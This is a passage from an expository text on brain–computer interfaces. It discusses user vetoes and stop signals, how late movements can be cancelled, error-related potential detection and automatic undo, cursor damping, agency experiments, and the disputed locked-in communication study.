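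*Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction* (Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to two exoskeletons simulated on a screen. Users chose the left or right hand with a long sideways look and stopped the movement with a short one, which overrode every other command. The researchers considered the system safe if a user could stop every unintended closing within two seconds, the time a hand took to close fully. All eight healthy participants and three of the four people with tetraplegia met this standard. *The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)* later described stroke survivors using a similar eye-movement stop with a real exoskeleton.

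Two seconds may be too long for a faster device. Suppose a robotic arm moves at 20 cm/s and the user takes half a second to notice that it is heading for the wrong cup. If the stop signal is an attempted hand movement, the detector might need another 0.68 seconds, the median delay at the looser setting in Candrea and colleagues' click study. The arm would travel almost 24 cm before stopping. Slowing the arm near objects or people would shorten this distance but also slow every correct action.

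Designers also have to decide what "stop" does. If a hand exoskeleton closes by mistake when the hand is empty, opening it is a good response, but if the hand is holding a glass, opening it drops the glass. If an arm freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. Where stopping is harmless, the system should accept weaker evidence for "stop" than for "go", because a false stop wastes a few seconds and a missed one could hurt someone.

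### The last 200 milliseconds

People often cancel movements they have begun to prepare. Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, argues that brain-controlled devices need this ability too, because circumstances can change between a decision and the movement. A pedestrian about to cross a road has to stop if a car appears. Many brain regions contribute to cancelling a movement, so a decoder trained only on attempts to move may fail to detect a cancellation.

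In a 2016 experiment, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can cancel a movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) also describes the experiment. Ten people played a "duel" against a computer. They could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked, and they won a point if a light was green but lost one if it had turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained an EEG classifier to detect the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins more than a second before a voluntary movement. From then on, the computer turned the light red whenever the classifier predicted a press.

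If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, people hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they usually couldn't avoid starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. They completed the press despite the red light in roughly 20% of trials, and started but stopped before pressing in about 15%.

In other trials the light turned red and the person didn't move, which could have meant either a cancelled movement or a false alarm. The researchers found a separate EEG sign of movement preparation in these trials but not when the red lights had come at random, so at least some of the cancellations were probably real.

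The 200 milliseconds include the time needed to see and react to the light, so people might be able to act on their own change of mind slightly later. *Probing for Intentions* cites an experiment with a different method that put the limit at about 130 milliseconds. Blankertz and colleagues expect the limit to vary from one movement to the next.

The readiness potential shows that someone is preparing to move, but they may still change their mind. A device that acts on it could carry out an action its user was about to cancel. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that the readiness potential should not trigger any critical action.

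They apply the same caution to their own group's work on emergency braking. In a driving simulator with 18 people, a detector that used brain and muscle signals could have started braking about 130 milliseconds sooner, which shortens the stopping distance by 3.66 metres at 100 km/h. But a driver preparing to brake may realise at the last moment that swerving would be better. The detector could instead tighten the seat belts, which does little harm if the driver changes their mind. An assistive arm could likewise turn towards a cup on early evidence but wait for a sustained attempt from the user before grasping it.

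For a person with paralysis, the device largely determines when it is too late to cancel an action. If it acts as soon as it detects preparation for a movement, the user may lose most of a second in which someone moving their own hand could still cancel. Waiting keeps that time available but makes the device feel slower. The participants in the duel could all move their legs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same limit applies to attempted movements after paralysis.

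### Undoing an action afterwards

Undoing takes effort only after a mistake, so it suits actions that are usually right and easy to reverse. The paralysed man in the UCLA study relied on undoing when he moved misplaced blocks. Undoing is much less useful if the command has to pass through an unreliable decoder.

Suppose a speller makes the right selection with probability $p$, including when the user wants the delete key. Each right selection brings the message one step closer to completion, by adding a correct letter or removing a wrong one. Each wrong selection adds a letter that the user will have to delete. The average progress per selection is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so each correct letter takes an average of

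$$\frac{1}{2p-1}$$

selections. If the user instead has a separate and perfectly reliable way to delete, each correct letter takes $1/p$ selections and $(1-p)/p$ deletions, or $(2-p)/p$ steps in total.

| Accuracy of the decoder | Steps per correct letter, deleting through the decoder | Steps per correct letter, deleting by a reliable separate signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 2 | 1.67 |
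| 60% | 5 | 2.33 |
| 50% | Never finishes, on average | 3 |

A separate delete signal hardly matters unless the decoder is poor, in which case the user may be unable to finish a sentence without one. Some systems try to detect the brain's response to a mistake and undo the action automatically, so that the user doesn't have to.

A person can't take back a message that someone has already read. Software can give them time to cancel by holding each message for a few seconds before sending it, but this also delays all the correct messages.

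### A veto for speech

A veto is a user's signal that stops or cancels an action already inferred or begun. In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) argue that speech BCIs need a separate veto command. They compare these devices with predictive text on a phone, which also changes what people write. A phone user sees a draft, can reject a suggested word and has to press "send" before anyone else reads it. Continuous synthetic speech has no draft, so other people hear a wrong word as soon as the user does.

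Asking for confirmation first would not fully solve this. Someone using a robotic arm usually has a clear goal, such as picking up a cup, and may not care which path the arm takes. But speakers often begin with what Maslen and Rainey call a hazy intention. They know they want to disagree, for instance, but find the words as they talk. The device then has no finished sentence to show them, and they care about the wording because it is how they express themselves.

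One objection to a separate stop command is that a user could just stop trying to speak. Maslen and Rainey accept that when people closely control an action, stopping it may not require a distinct kind of command. The need for one grows as the software controls more of the action. If a language model has already completed the sentence, the voice may continue after the user has stopped supplying words.

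A veto can cut off the rest of a sentence, but it can't take back what people have already heard. At Casey Harrell's average speed of 56 words a minute, a user who needs a second to notice a mistake and signal would stop the voice about one word too late. Harrell's system gives him a draft that he can correct by gaze before the voice reads it out, but this slows the conversation. If the voice speaks immediately, a user might want a second button that says "Sorry, that's not what I meant".

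### When the veto fails along with the command

A veto is least useful if it fails whenever the decoder does. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* discusses three ways users lose control: predictive software shapes the output, the user can't reliably produce the right brain activity, or something interferes with the signal. A veto sent through the same decoder could help with the first problem, but the other two may disable the veto as well.

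For example, suppose a decoder gets 10% of commands wrong and misses 10% of vetoes. If these failures were independent, 1% of all commands would be wrong and go uncorrected. But suppose both error rates are 2% on nine days out of ten and, because of signal drift, 82% on the tenth. Each rate still averages 10%, but 6.8% of commands are now wrong and uncorrected, almost all of them on the bad day.

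A confirmation step can fail for the same reason as the original selection. If drift pulls the cursor to the left, it may select the wrong object on the left of the screen, and if the "Yes" button is also on the left, the same drift can confirm the mistake. Putting "Yes" on the opposite side from the selected object would help, though a decoder that had failed more generally could still select "Yes".

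A user can veto an action through an independent channel, a signal that doesn't depend on the decoder, such as a jaw movement or a glance. This is why the eye-movement stop helped Witkowski and colleagues' volunteers even though the EEG decoder was no better. But *NeuroCommitSSM* notes that eye trackers can lose calibration or have their view blocked. The robot in *MindEye-OmniAssist* uses gaze for both the command and the confirmation, so if the tracker reads too low, the system could infer the wrong object and then mistake an ordinary look at the scene for "agree".

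Even separate signals can fail together if they share equipment. Nann and colleagues recorded the EEG and the eye movements with one wireless amplifier, so a lost connection would cut off both the command and the veto. This is fairly safe if the device moves only while it receives a command. An arm like the one in NI-ACT, which reads the goal once and then takes no further commands, would keep moving.

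Using the eyes to control a device also makes it harder to look around freely, and some of the people who most need a BCI can't control their gaze. They may have no independent signal for stopping the device, so someone else has to be able to stop it. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot, controlled through muscle signals, with a stop button on its head for a caregiver or researcher to press. Its motors also stop when they meet too much resistance. During the study, a control error caused the arm to touch the user's torso, but the user wasn't injured. The resistance limit works when nobody is nearby, but it can't detect a mistake that meets little resistance, such as bringing the wrong cup.

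## Detecting mistakes from the user's brain response

A deliberate veto requires the user to notice a mistake, decide to stop it and produce a signal that the system can read. But the brain also responds to mistakes without deliberate effort, and a BCI can try to detect this response. On the scalp, it appears as an error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in voltage after the user perceives a mistake.

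A system that detects an ErrP can cancel the last action, slow a movement in progress, or use the response as a training signal to make fewer mistakes later. False alarms do more harm in some of these uses than in others, so a detector that is too inaccurate for cancelling actions may still be good enough for training.

### Finding an ErrP in a single trial

When a cursor controlled by EEG steps the wrong way, the user's average brain response has a small positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the step, a larger negative one at 250 milliseconds and another large positive one at 320, according to the review *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014). This response is strongest over the front and middle of the head, and seems to originate in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the brain that helps to monitor actions. The response comes sooner when people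 make the mistake themselves, with a negative peak within 50 to 100 milliseconds of pressing a wrong key under time pressure.

Researchers find these peaks by averaging many trials, but a BCI has to detect an error from a single trial. Typically, the software takes the signals from a few electrodes near the top of the head, filters out frequencies above 10 or 20 Hz, and keeps the part from about 200 to 600 milliseconds after the action became visible. A classifier, trained on brain responses to right and wrong actions, multiplies each voltage by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above a threshold, the software reports an error.

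Suppose the score is the voltage at 320 milliseconds minus the voltage at 250. It averages 0 microvolts after correct actions and 8.5 after wrong ones, but other brain activity makes it vary with a standard deviation of 4. With a threshold of 5.1, the detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct actions. Raising the threshold to 8.2 reduces the false alarms to 2% of correct actions, but the detector then catches only 53% of errors.

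The software also has to know when the user saw the mistake. This is easy if the cursor moves in steps, but harder if it gradually drifts off course. The designer cannot look for one standard response shape either. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, compared the peaks reported for different kinds of error and could not match each kind to a particular waveform. But a given person's response is fairly stable, and Chavarriaga and colleagues cite classifiers that worked just as well several months after calibration.

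Typical single-trial accuracy has been estimated at about 80%, though recent figures are sometimes higher. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had 12 healthy adults watch a computer-controlled figure move through a maze and press a button whenever it disobeyed an arrow. Their best classifier was 82% accurate when people had only the picture, and 91% when a tone and a vibration also signalled whether the move was right. When the tone contradicted the picture, accuracy was 82%, compared with 88% when the two agreed.

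These results may overstate how well the classifier would work in a BCI. Liu and colleagues aligned the error recordings to a button press, but the other recordings contained no press. The classifier could therefore have partly learned to detect the press, which a paralysed user would not make.

### When automatic undo helps

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct actions, and the system undoes whatever it flags. If the decoder gets 10 actions in 100 wrong, the detector misses two and the system undoes nine of the 90 correct actions, so wrong outcomes rise from 10 to 11. If the decoder gets 30 in 100 wrong, the detector misses six and the system undoes seven of the 70 correct actions, so wrong outcomes fall from 30 to 13.

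If $e$ is the decoder's error rate, $D$ the share of errors that the detector catches and $F$ the share of right actions that it flags, automatic undo reduces wrong outcomes only when

$$eD > (1-e)F$$

In this example, the detector neither helps nor hurts the user at an error rate of about 11%. Below that rate, the user is better off without the detector or with a stricter one. The table uses the two thresholds from the example above.

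| Wrong actions per 100 without undo | With undo, catching 80% and wrongly flagging 10% | With undo, catching 53% and wrongly flagging 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 11 |
| 30 | 13 | 15.5 |

As the decoder improves, the detector should become stricter. If its threshold stays the same, the system could make the results worse.

The calculation counts every caught error as solved. This is correct with two options, because the system can switch to the other one. With more options, undoing only takes the user back to the start, although some spellers then try the second most likely letter. The calculation also counts an unnecessary undo as equal to an uncaught mistake. If an uncaught mistake is five times as bad, the detector in the example is worth using whenever the decoder's error rate is above about 2.4%.

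Results from real systems depend on the same choices. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferrez and Millán in which two people moved a cursor by imagining movements, and the software reversed a step when it detected an ErrP. The detector was about 80% accurate, and decoding errors fell from about 30% to less than 9%. The 9% figure probably leaves out correct steps that the software reversed. If the detector was 80% accurate for both wrong and correct steps, then in every 100 steps the software would leave 6 of the 30 wrong ones in place and reverse 14 of the 70 correct ones. Counting both, errors would fall only from 30% to 20%. In a larger test with 13 healthy people, accuracy rose from about 70% to 80%.

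Using ErrPs to correct errors in spellers has had mixed results. An early test with two people found little or no benefit, while a later one with 12 healthy people reported a 40% increase in writing speed. In another study, six people with severe motor impairments, five of them with ALS, also communicated more information per selection with ErrP correction. But some users of a different speller preferred to switch the correction off even though their ErrPs were easy to detect. They saw no benefit, and it is presumably irritating when the computer deletes a correct letter.

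### Correcting a robot's choice

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-option task that suits automatic correction well. Participants watched a robot called Baxter reach for one of two objects, and a light showed them which object was right. Baxter chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and first moved its arm sideways to reveal its choice. A switch under the arm signalled to the EEG software exactly when the movement began. If the software detected an ErrP, Baxter changed direction and reached for the other object.

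None of the participants had trained for the task. The software learned from 50 trials at the start of each session and retrained itself after each further block of 50. Five people used the live version. The team analysed data from four and excluded one who had been meditating during the task.

Baxter was wrong 30% of the time, so changing its choice when the detector flagged it would help if the detector was more than 2.3 times as likely to flag a wrong choice as a right one. For a robot that was wrong only 5% of the time, the detector would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

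When the software misread the EEG, Baxter either ignored the participant's response or abandoned a correct choice. This often produced a second ErrP that was much easier to classify than the first. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues analysed these second responses only after the sessions, but a future robot could use them during the task to change direction again. Suppose the first correction leaves 13 wrong choices in 100, and a second detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About six choices in 100 would then be wrong. The arm would have to move slowly enough for the software to read both signals in time.

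The experiment tests the correction without the rest of a BCI. Baxter's first choice didn't depend on the participant's brain activity, and the participant knew which choice to want from the light. In a full system, the same person would also have to produce the original command, and tiredness or inattention could weaken both the command signal and the brain's response to a mistake.

### Damping a movement under way

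Undoing a mistake works well for separate choices, such as letters. When someone steers a cursor, the system needs to respond while the movement is still going wrong, and electrodes inside the brain can provide a cleaner signal for detecting the error.

In 2017, Even-Chen and colleagues built an error detector for monkeys that used a BCI to select targets on a grid. It used activity in the motor and premotor cortex to detect when a monkey was about to select, or had just selected, the wrong target. The system then allowed more time for a correction or deleted the selection, which significantly improved performance. The detector assessed only the outcome of each selection, not the path towards it.

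In *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023) tried to detect errors during the movement. A Kalman filter translated a monkey's neural activity into movements of a virtual index finger and of the other three fingers as a group. Classifiers running alongside the filter checked the last 200 milliseconds of the same activity for signs that a finger was moving away from its target. When they detected an error, the software stopped that finger for 200 milliseconds, then allowed no further corrections for 400 milliseconds so that the finger couldn't get stuck.

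The team set the thresholds to keep false alarms below 5%. Over two days of live use, the classifiers caught an average of 28.1% of wrong movements and flagged 4.7% of correct ones. Even this low detection rate reduced the time that the three-finger group spent moving in and out of its target before settling, by 30% on one day and 23% on the other. The total time to reach the targets did not fall significantly. Only one monkey took part in the live tests.

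A brief stop does little harm after a false alarm, because the finger stays where it is and soon starts moving again. Reversing the movement would correct real errors faster, but every false alarm would move the finger away from its target.

### Damping errors in people

*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier and colleagues, February 2026) describes a similar test in people. Three men with spinal cord injuries moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to surrounding targets and back. The software classified their motor cortex activity in successive 80-millisecond windows, and whenever it detected a probable error, it reduced the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value. Slowing the cursor rather than stopping it lets the user see which way it is going and steer it back.

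Suppose a cursor moves away from its target at 10 cm/s for half a second. Without damping, it goes 5 cm off course. If the detector reacts after a tenth of a second, the cursor travels 1 cm at full speed and 1.2 cm at the reduced speed, so it ends up 2.2 cm off course. A false alarm lasting 80 milliseconds would reduce the cursor's progress by about half a centimetre.

To train the classifier, the team labelled brain activity as erroneous whenever the cursor was moving away from the target. They also gave this label to the 200 milliseconds before each error began, which let the classifier detect errors sooner on recorded data without a significant loss of accuracy. For all four men whose recordings they analysed, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the more common category.

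In live use, the benefits depended on how well each man could already control the cursor:

| Participant | Control without damping | What improved significantly with damping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C2 | Poor, with weak signals from one of his two motor arrays | Successful trials, targets reached per second and reported difficulty |
| P2 | Intermediate, nearly ten years after implantation | All six measures, including the straightness of the path |
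| P4 | Nearly 100% of trials successful | Distance from the ideal path and reported difficulty |

All three men found the task easier with damping. The researchers hadn't told them that the experiment compared decoders, though the men could sometimes tell from how the cursor moved.

Slowing a cursor can make it easier to control even if the slowing has nothing to do with errors. Gontier and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, since the average speed often didn't fall significantly. Slowing the cursor equally often at random moments would be a stronger check. The order of the tests may also have favoured damping slightly. Each session began with undamped trials, when the men were still warming up, and some ended with extra undamped trials, when they may have been tired.

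The classifier also worked in tasks it had not been trained on. P2 used it in a game where he had to grab a target and drag it to the centre, and he completed more trials per second. P4 used it in a video game to hold a virtual robotic arm still under an ice dispenser, and finished sooner. Damping is especially useful when holding the arm still because small unwanted movements matter more than speed.

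The error detector needs recalibration every day, like the movement decoder. The two also share electrodes, so they can fail together. An error-related potential (ErrP) detector with its own scalp electrodes would avoid this.

### Learning from mistakes

A system can use an ErrP to avoid similar mistakes later, rather than to correct the current action. Recalibration from inferred targets relies on what the cursor did, while an ErrP is separate evidence of whether the user thought the movement was right.

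If there are only two choices, a flagged mistake also implies the right answer. For example, if the decoder chose "left" and the user's brain responded as if to an error, the software can relabel that activity as "right" and retrain the decoder. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite an analysis of recordings from eight people directing their attention left or right, in which this relabelling improved the decoder. With eight possible targets, though, an ErrP rules out only one.

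Relabelling can make good data worse for the same reason that undoing can. If a two-choice decoder is wrong 10% of the time, the detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right actions will flag 17 of every 100 actions, nine of which were right. Reversing the labels of all 17 would leave 11 wrong labels instead of 10. Discarding the flagged actions would be better, because only two of the remaining 83, or 2.4%, would have the wrong label.

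A robot can also learn from ErrPs by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. For example, an action might earn +1 if the detector finds no ErrP and −1 if it does. With a detector that flags 80% of errors and 10% of right actions, right actions earn an average of 0.8 and wrong ones −0.6, so the robot can soon tell them apart. Even if the detector flagged 55% of errors and 45% of right actions, the averages would be −0.1 for wrong actions and 0.1 for right ones. The robot could still learn, but it would need roughly 200 examples of each action to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. This weaker detector would be useless for undoing actions unless the decoder was wrong at least 45% of the time.

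Some of this work has used live feedback. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe one experiment in which two people chose a destination for a simulated robot and watched it move. The robot learned to reach the chosen destination in 92% of cases for one person and 75% for the other.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robotic arm on a harder task. It had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box or other obstacles. A classifier estimated the probability of an ErrP, and the arm's reward included one minus that probability, so the reward was higher when an error seemed less likely. The arm also received rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

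| Rewards used in training | Success rate in the last third of training |
| --- | --- |
| Task completion and collisions only | 0% |
| The same, plus decoded EEG | 39% |
| The same, plus a hand-designed score for following a good path | 54% |

Kim and colleagues call the EEG result comparable to the hand-designed reward, though 39% is noticeably below 54% and the results varied widely. The EEG clearly did better than no guidance. But nobody watched the simulated arm; the software replayed EEG from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot make mistakes. Those people could not react to the new movements, so something else must have determined when the arm received an error response. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from rewards as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that a person's ErrPs would reveal how they want a robot to move.

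Live training could be harder because the user's brain response may change as it goes on. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that ErrPs become smaller when errors are common and when people watch the device instead of controlling it. The EEG-guided arm succeeded only 2% of the time in the first third of training, so someone who watched dozens of failed attempts might react less to each one.

### What the user is reacting to

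An ErrP shows that something seems to have gone wrong, but it doesn't identify the mistake. The decoder may have misread the user. The user may have made a slip, such as imagining a left-hand movement when they wanted to go right. Or the robot may have dropped the correct cup. Watching somebody else make a mistake can also produce an ErrP.

ErrPs could also be a response to surprise. An influential theory holds that the brain produces them when an outcome differs from what it predicted, and in most experiments errors are rarer than correct actions. To test this, researchers made the interface wrong 40% or 50% of the time. The ErrPs were smaller but still present, so rarity contributes to the response without fully explaining it.

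Milekovic, Ball and colleagues (2013), in *Detection of Error Related Neuronal Responses Recorded by Electrocorticography in Humans*, separated two kinds of mistake in a video game. Four people with epilepsy, who had ECoG electrodes for medical reasons, used a joystick to steer a spaceship around falling blocks. Occasionally the ship moved opposite to their steering for half a second (a movement error) or hit a block (an outcome error). Software could detect both kinds of error from the recordings, to within 300 to 400 milliseconds. The team's earlier analysis had ruled out surprise, movement and the sight of the event as explanations for the signals. This is good evidence that the brain responds to errors as such, although none of these errors came from a decoder misreading what the person intended.

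The signal that Gontier and colleagues detected may have another cause. It began before the cursor moved away from the target, and they suggest that the men could already tell the cursor was about to go wrong. But the neural activity also contained less information about the direction to the target just before and during an error. The men's signals may have briefly become harder to decode, causing the error, and the detector may have picked up the poor signal instead of their reaction to the cursor. Either explanation would justify slowing the cursor, but a poor signal wouldn't show that the user disagreed with the decoder.

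The cause matters most when the system learns from the response:

| What happened | Should the system undo the action? | Should the decoder learn that it was wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decoder misread the command | Yes | Yes |
| The user gave the wrong command by mistake | Yes | No, because it decoded the command correctly |
| The gripper dropped the right cup | No, it should try again | No, but the robot could improve its grip |
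| The robot did the right thing in an unexpected way | No | No |

A robot that treated every ErrP as a punishment might learn to be predictable instead of useful. If it took a longer but safer route around a hot pan, the user's surprise could teach it to return to the shorter one. The user could prevent this by telling the system what had gone wrong. So for any action harder to reverse than a cursor movement, the system would do better to treat an ErrP as a reason to pause and ask than as proof that the decoder was wrong.

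## Whether users can tell that they were misread

Pausing to ask the user helps only if the user knows the answer. A system could ask whether the outcome was wrong, as when the arm brings the phone but the user wanted the cup. It could also ask whether the arm followed the user's attempt or the software chose for them.

A user only has to notice that the outcome is wrong to correct a mistake. Casey Harrell can mark a decoded sentence as wrong because he remembers what he meant, even if he doesn't know what caused the error. An error-related potential (ErrP), the brain's response to a perceived error, doesn't reveal the cause either. But a user has to know whether she or the system produced a movement to judge how far to trust the system, or who is responsible when a robotic arm knocks over a glass. This is hardest to tell when the outcome is good, such as when an AI copilot corrects a badly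 decoded reach.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action oneself.

### Felt control follows the cursor

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining that they were clasping one hand. An arrow showed them which hand to imagine, and an EEG decoder moved the cursor. The software then sometimes delayed the cursor, reversed it or moved it at random. After each trial, participants answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control.

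| What the cursor did | Trials in which people claimed control |
| --- | --- |
| Followed the decoder at once | 84% |
| Followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved opposite to the decoder's output | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% |

The first three results come from eight of the 15 participants. The last comes from all 15, who varied widely. In a second experiment with the other seven, delays of up to a second made no measurable difference.

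People's answers about whether they were in control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction of the arrow. When this share was above roughly 62–68%, they usually said they were in control, whatever the software was doing. After the researchers accounted for the cursor's movement, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in answers. The decoder read people's brain activity about equally well in every condition, so doing the mental task worse doesn't explain why they felt less control in some conditions.

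Two errors could cancel out. If the decoder misread "left" as "right" and the software then reversed the direction, the cursor went left as the person wanted, and the person tended to feel in control.

"Yes" was a reasonable guess, because the participants were trying to move the cursor left and it went left. Some may also have thought they were being asked whether they had succeeded. They had practised for only about 80 trials. Someone who has used a BCI for years might be better at sensing when they aren't controlling the cursor, and Evans and colleagues suggest testing skilled users.

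### Control that people did not have

Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, used no BCI. They fitted 36 healthy people with an EEG cap and told them they could close a virtual third hand, projected on the table between their real hands, by imagining it closing. The cap did not control the hand, which closed on a random 80% of trials. Even so, 29 of the 36 reported at least some control.

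Participants had to believe that the BCI was working to feel that they controlled the virtual hand. In the first and last blocks, participants still imagined the movement and saw the hand close, but the researchers told them that the BCI was off. Eight people who later repeated only these blocks reported no control. When the virtual fingers appeared to break, participants' skin conductance also rose more if they thought they were controlling the hand.

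To a user, a fake BCI that works 80% of the time looks just like a real one that is 80% accurate. A user could easily tell them apart by not imagining the movement and seeing whether the virtual hand still moves, but participants were told to imagine the movement on every trial with the virtual hand.

Adding some fake successes can also make users feel more in control of a real BCI. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which sham movements raised the success rate from 80% to 90%, and average ratings of agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In another experiment it describes, feedback that exaggerated people's success helped those who were bad at the mental task but made those who were good at it worse. In the paper's own test with 22 healthy people, a virtual hand felt more like part of the body than a pair of blocks did. At a given level of performance,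 people who felt this more strongly also felt more in control. A lifelike device might therefore make users feel more in control than they are.

People notice poor control. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), people used EEG to make a robotic hand press a key whenever they chose. Among the 27 included in the analysis, those with less control over the hand felt less agency. The seven users interviewed for *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025) reported only partial or low control, and credited some of the actions to the computer. In both studies, people could often see the device fail to do what they wanted, so the results fit the idea that they judge their control by the outcome.

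### When the moving hand is the user's own

Someone with paralysis who uses an implant every week may judge differently. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a man with tetraplegia who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. When he attempted a hand movement, a sleeve moved his own hand by stimulating his forearm muscles.

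In the experiment, the sleeve made the participant's hand perform either the decoded movement or its opposite, such as opening instead of closing. A virtual hand, displayed over his hidden real one, also did one or the other. He then said whether he had generated the movement. He almost always said yes when both hands made the decoded movement, and almost always said no when both made the opposite one.

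When the real and virtual hands didn't match, his answers were mixed and depended little on which hand was correct. But they did depend on the timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before the movement. The same mismatch could therefore feel like his own action on one trial and not on the next, partly because of the state of his brain beforehand. Vision didn't dominate as it did for Evans and colleagues' volunteers, perhaps because he could also sense his hand moving. However, this is only one man, and he made an explicit judgement after every movement, which people don't do in everyday life.

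Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, looked for a less direct sign of agency in the same man over 12 sessions. He watched a clock hand and reported when he had felt his own hand close. In some blocks, the sleeve closed it without his intending it. He placed intended movements 526 milliseconds before they happened and unintended ones 355 milliseconds before. An intended movement felt about 170 milliseconds earlier than an unintended one, and so closer to the intention. However, Bertoni and colleagues give an interquartile range of about 300 milliseconds for his reports of intended movements, so a single report couldn't show whether he had intended a movement.

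### When a copilot's help looks like success

People in these experiments felt in control because the device did what they wanted, and a good copilot makes that happen more often. Suppose a woman's weak signals move the cursor towards her target 55% of the time, and a copilot raises this to 80%. If she responds as Evans and colleagues' participants did, she will start saying she is in control most of the time, when before she usually said she wasn't, even though her signals are no better.

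In one sense she would be right, because she wanted the cup, tried to get it and got it. But she could easily overestimate how well the system reads her. If signal drift slowly degrades the decoder, the copilot may hide the decline until she reaches for something outside its goal set, such as a napkin, and the arm suddenly no longer seems to go where she wants. Her sense of agency would also be poor evidence of responsibility. If the arm broke something on the way to a cup she wanted, she might sincerely say that she had steered it, even though the copilot had done most of the steering.

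A user is well placed to notice when the system has inferred the wrong goal, because she can compare the outcome with what she wanted. This comparison is less reliable when her intention was vague. For example, a user who wanted to say something friendly may accept a suggested sentence and later remember it as her own idea. The experiments on cursors and hands don't test this.

There is little direct evidence about copilots. In McMahan and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, participants felt they had about as much influence with selective help as without help, but they were using joysticks. Evans and colleagues altered the delay and direction of the cursor, and Bashford and Mehring removed participants' control completely. Neither team added software that inferred a goal and helped to reach it. Nobody appears to have asked BCI users what the copilot contributed to each movement and compared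 their answers with the system's records.

Such a test would vary the copilot's help without telling the user when. In some trials the copilot would spoil a correctly read command, and in others it would rescue a misread one. After each trial, the user would say whether the result was what they wanted and how much of the steering was theirs. Users who answered only the first question accurately could be trusted to correct mistakes but would need other information to judge how much the copilot was helping. A short daily session without the copilot could provide some of that information by showing them how the decoder performs alone.

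### Answers that nobody can confirm

All of these participants could say what they had experienced. A person in the completely locked-in state can't voluntarily move any muscle, including the eye muscles, but may be conscious. If a computer announces "yes" when they meant "no", they may hear the mistake but be able to object only through the same decoder. Family and doctors can't check the answer against a nod or a glance. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024) notes that complete paralysis of the eyes even prevents the detection of consciousness.

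In January 2017, Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues claimed in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* to have restored yes/no communication to four completely locked-in people with ALS. They used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. The patients listened to questions and thought "yes" or "no", and the team reported that the computer identified more than 70% of the answers correctly.

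Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, could not reproduce this. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019), he trained a classifier on the published data. The classifier got 49.4% of the answers right, where guessing would give about 50%, and was not significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

Spüler also found a serious flaw in the original statistics. The team had averaged each channel's signal over all the questions and sessions, then treated the 20 measurement channels as independent evidence. But the channels largely recorded the same thing, so a chance difference between "yes" and "no" answers could appear in most of them and look significant. To show this, Spüler shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels at random, which should have removed any difference. The original method still found a significant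 difference in all ten shuffles.

Spüler's result removes the published reason for believing that the recordings contained an answer. It doesn't prove that no method could have found one, because he lacked some of the team's data and the full details of their classifier. Scientific American reported that an independent expert and two more whistle-blowers confirmed his findings. Niels Birbaumer, who led the original work, and his colleagues published a rebuttal.

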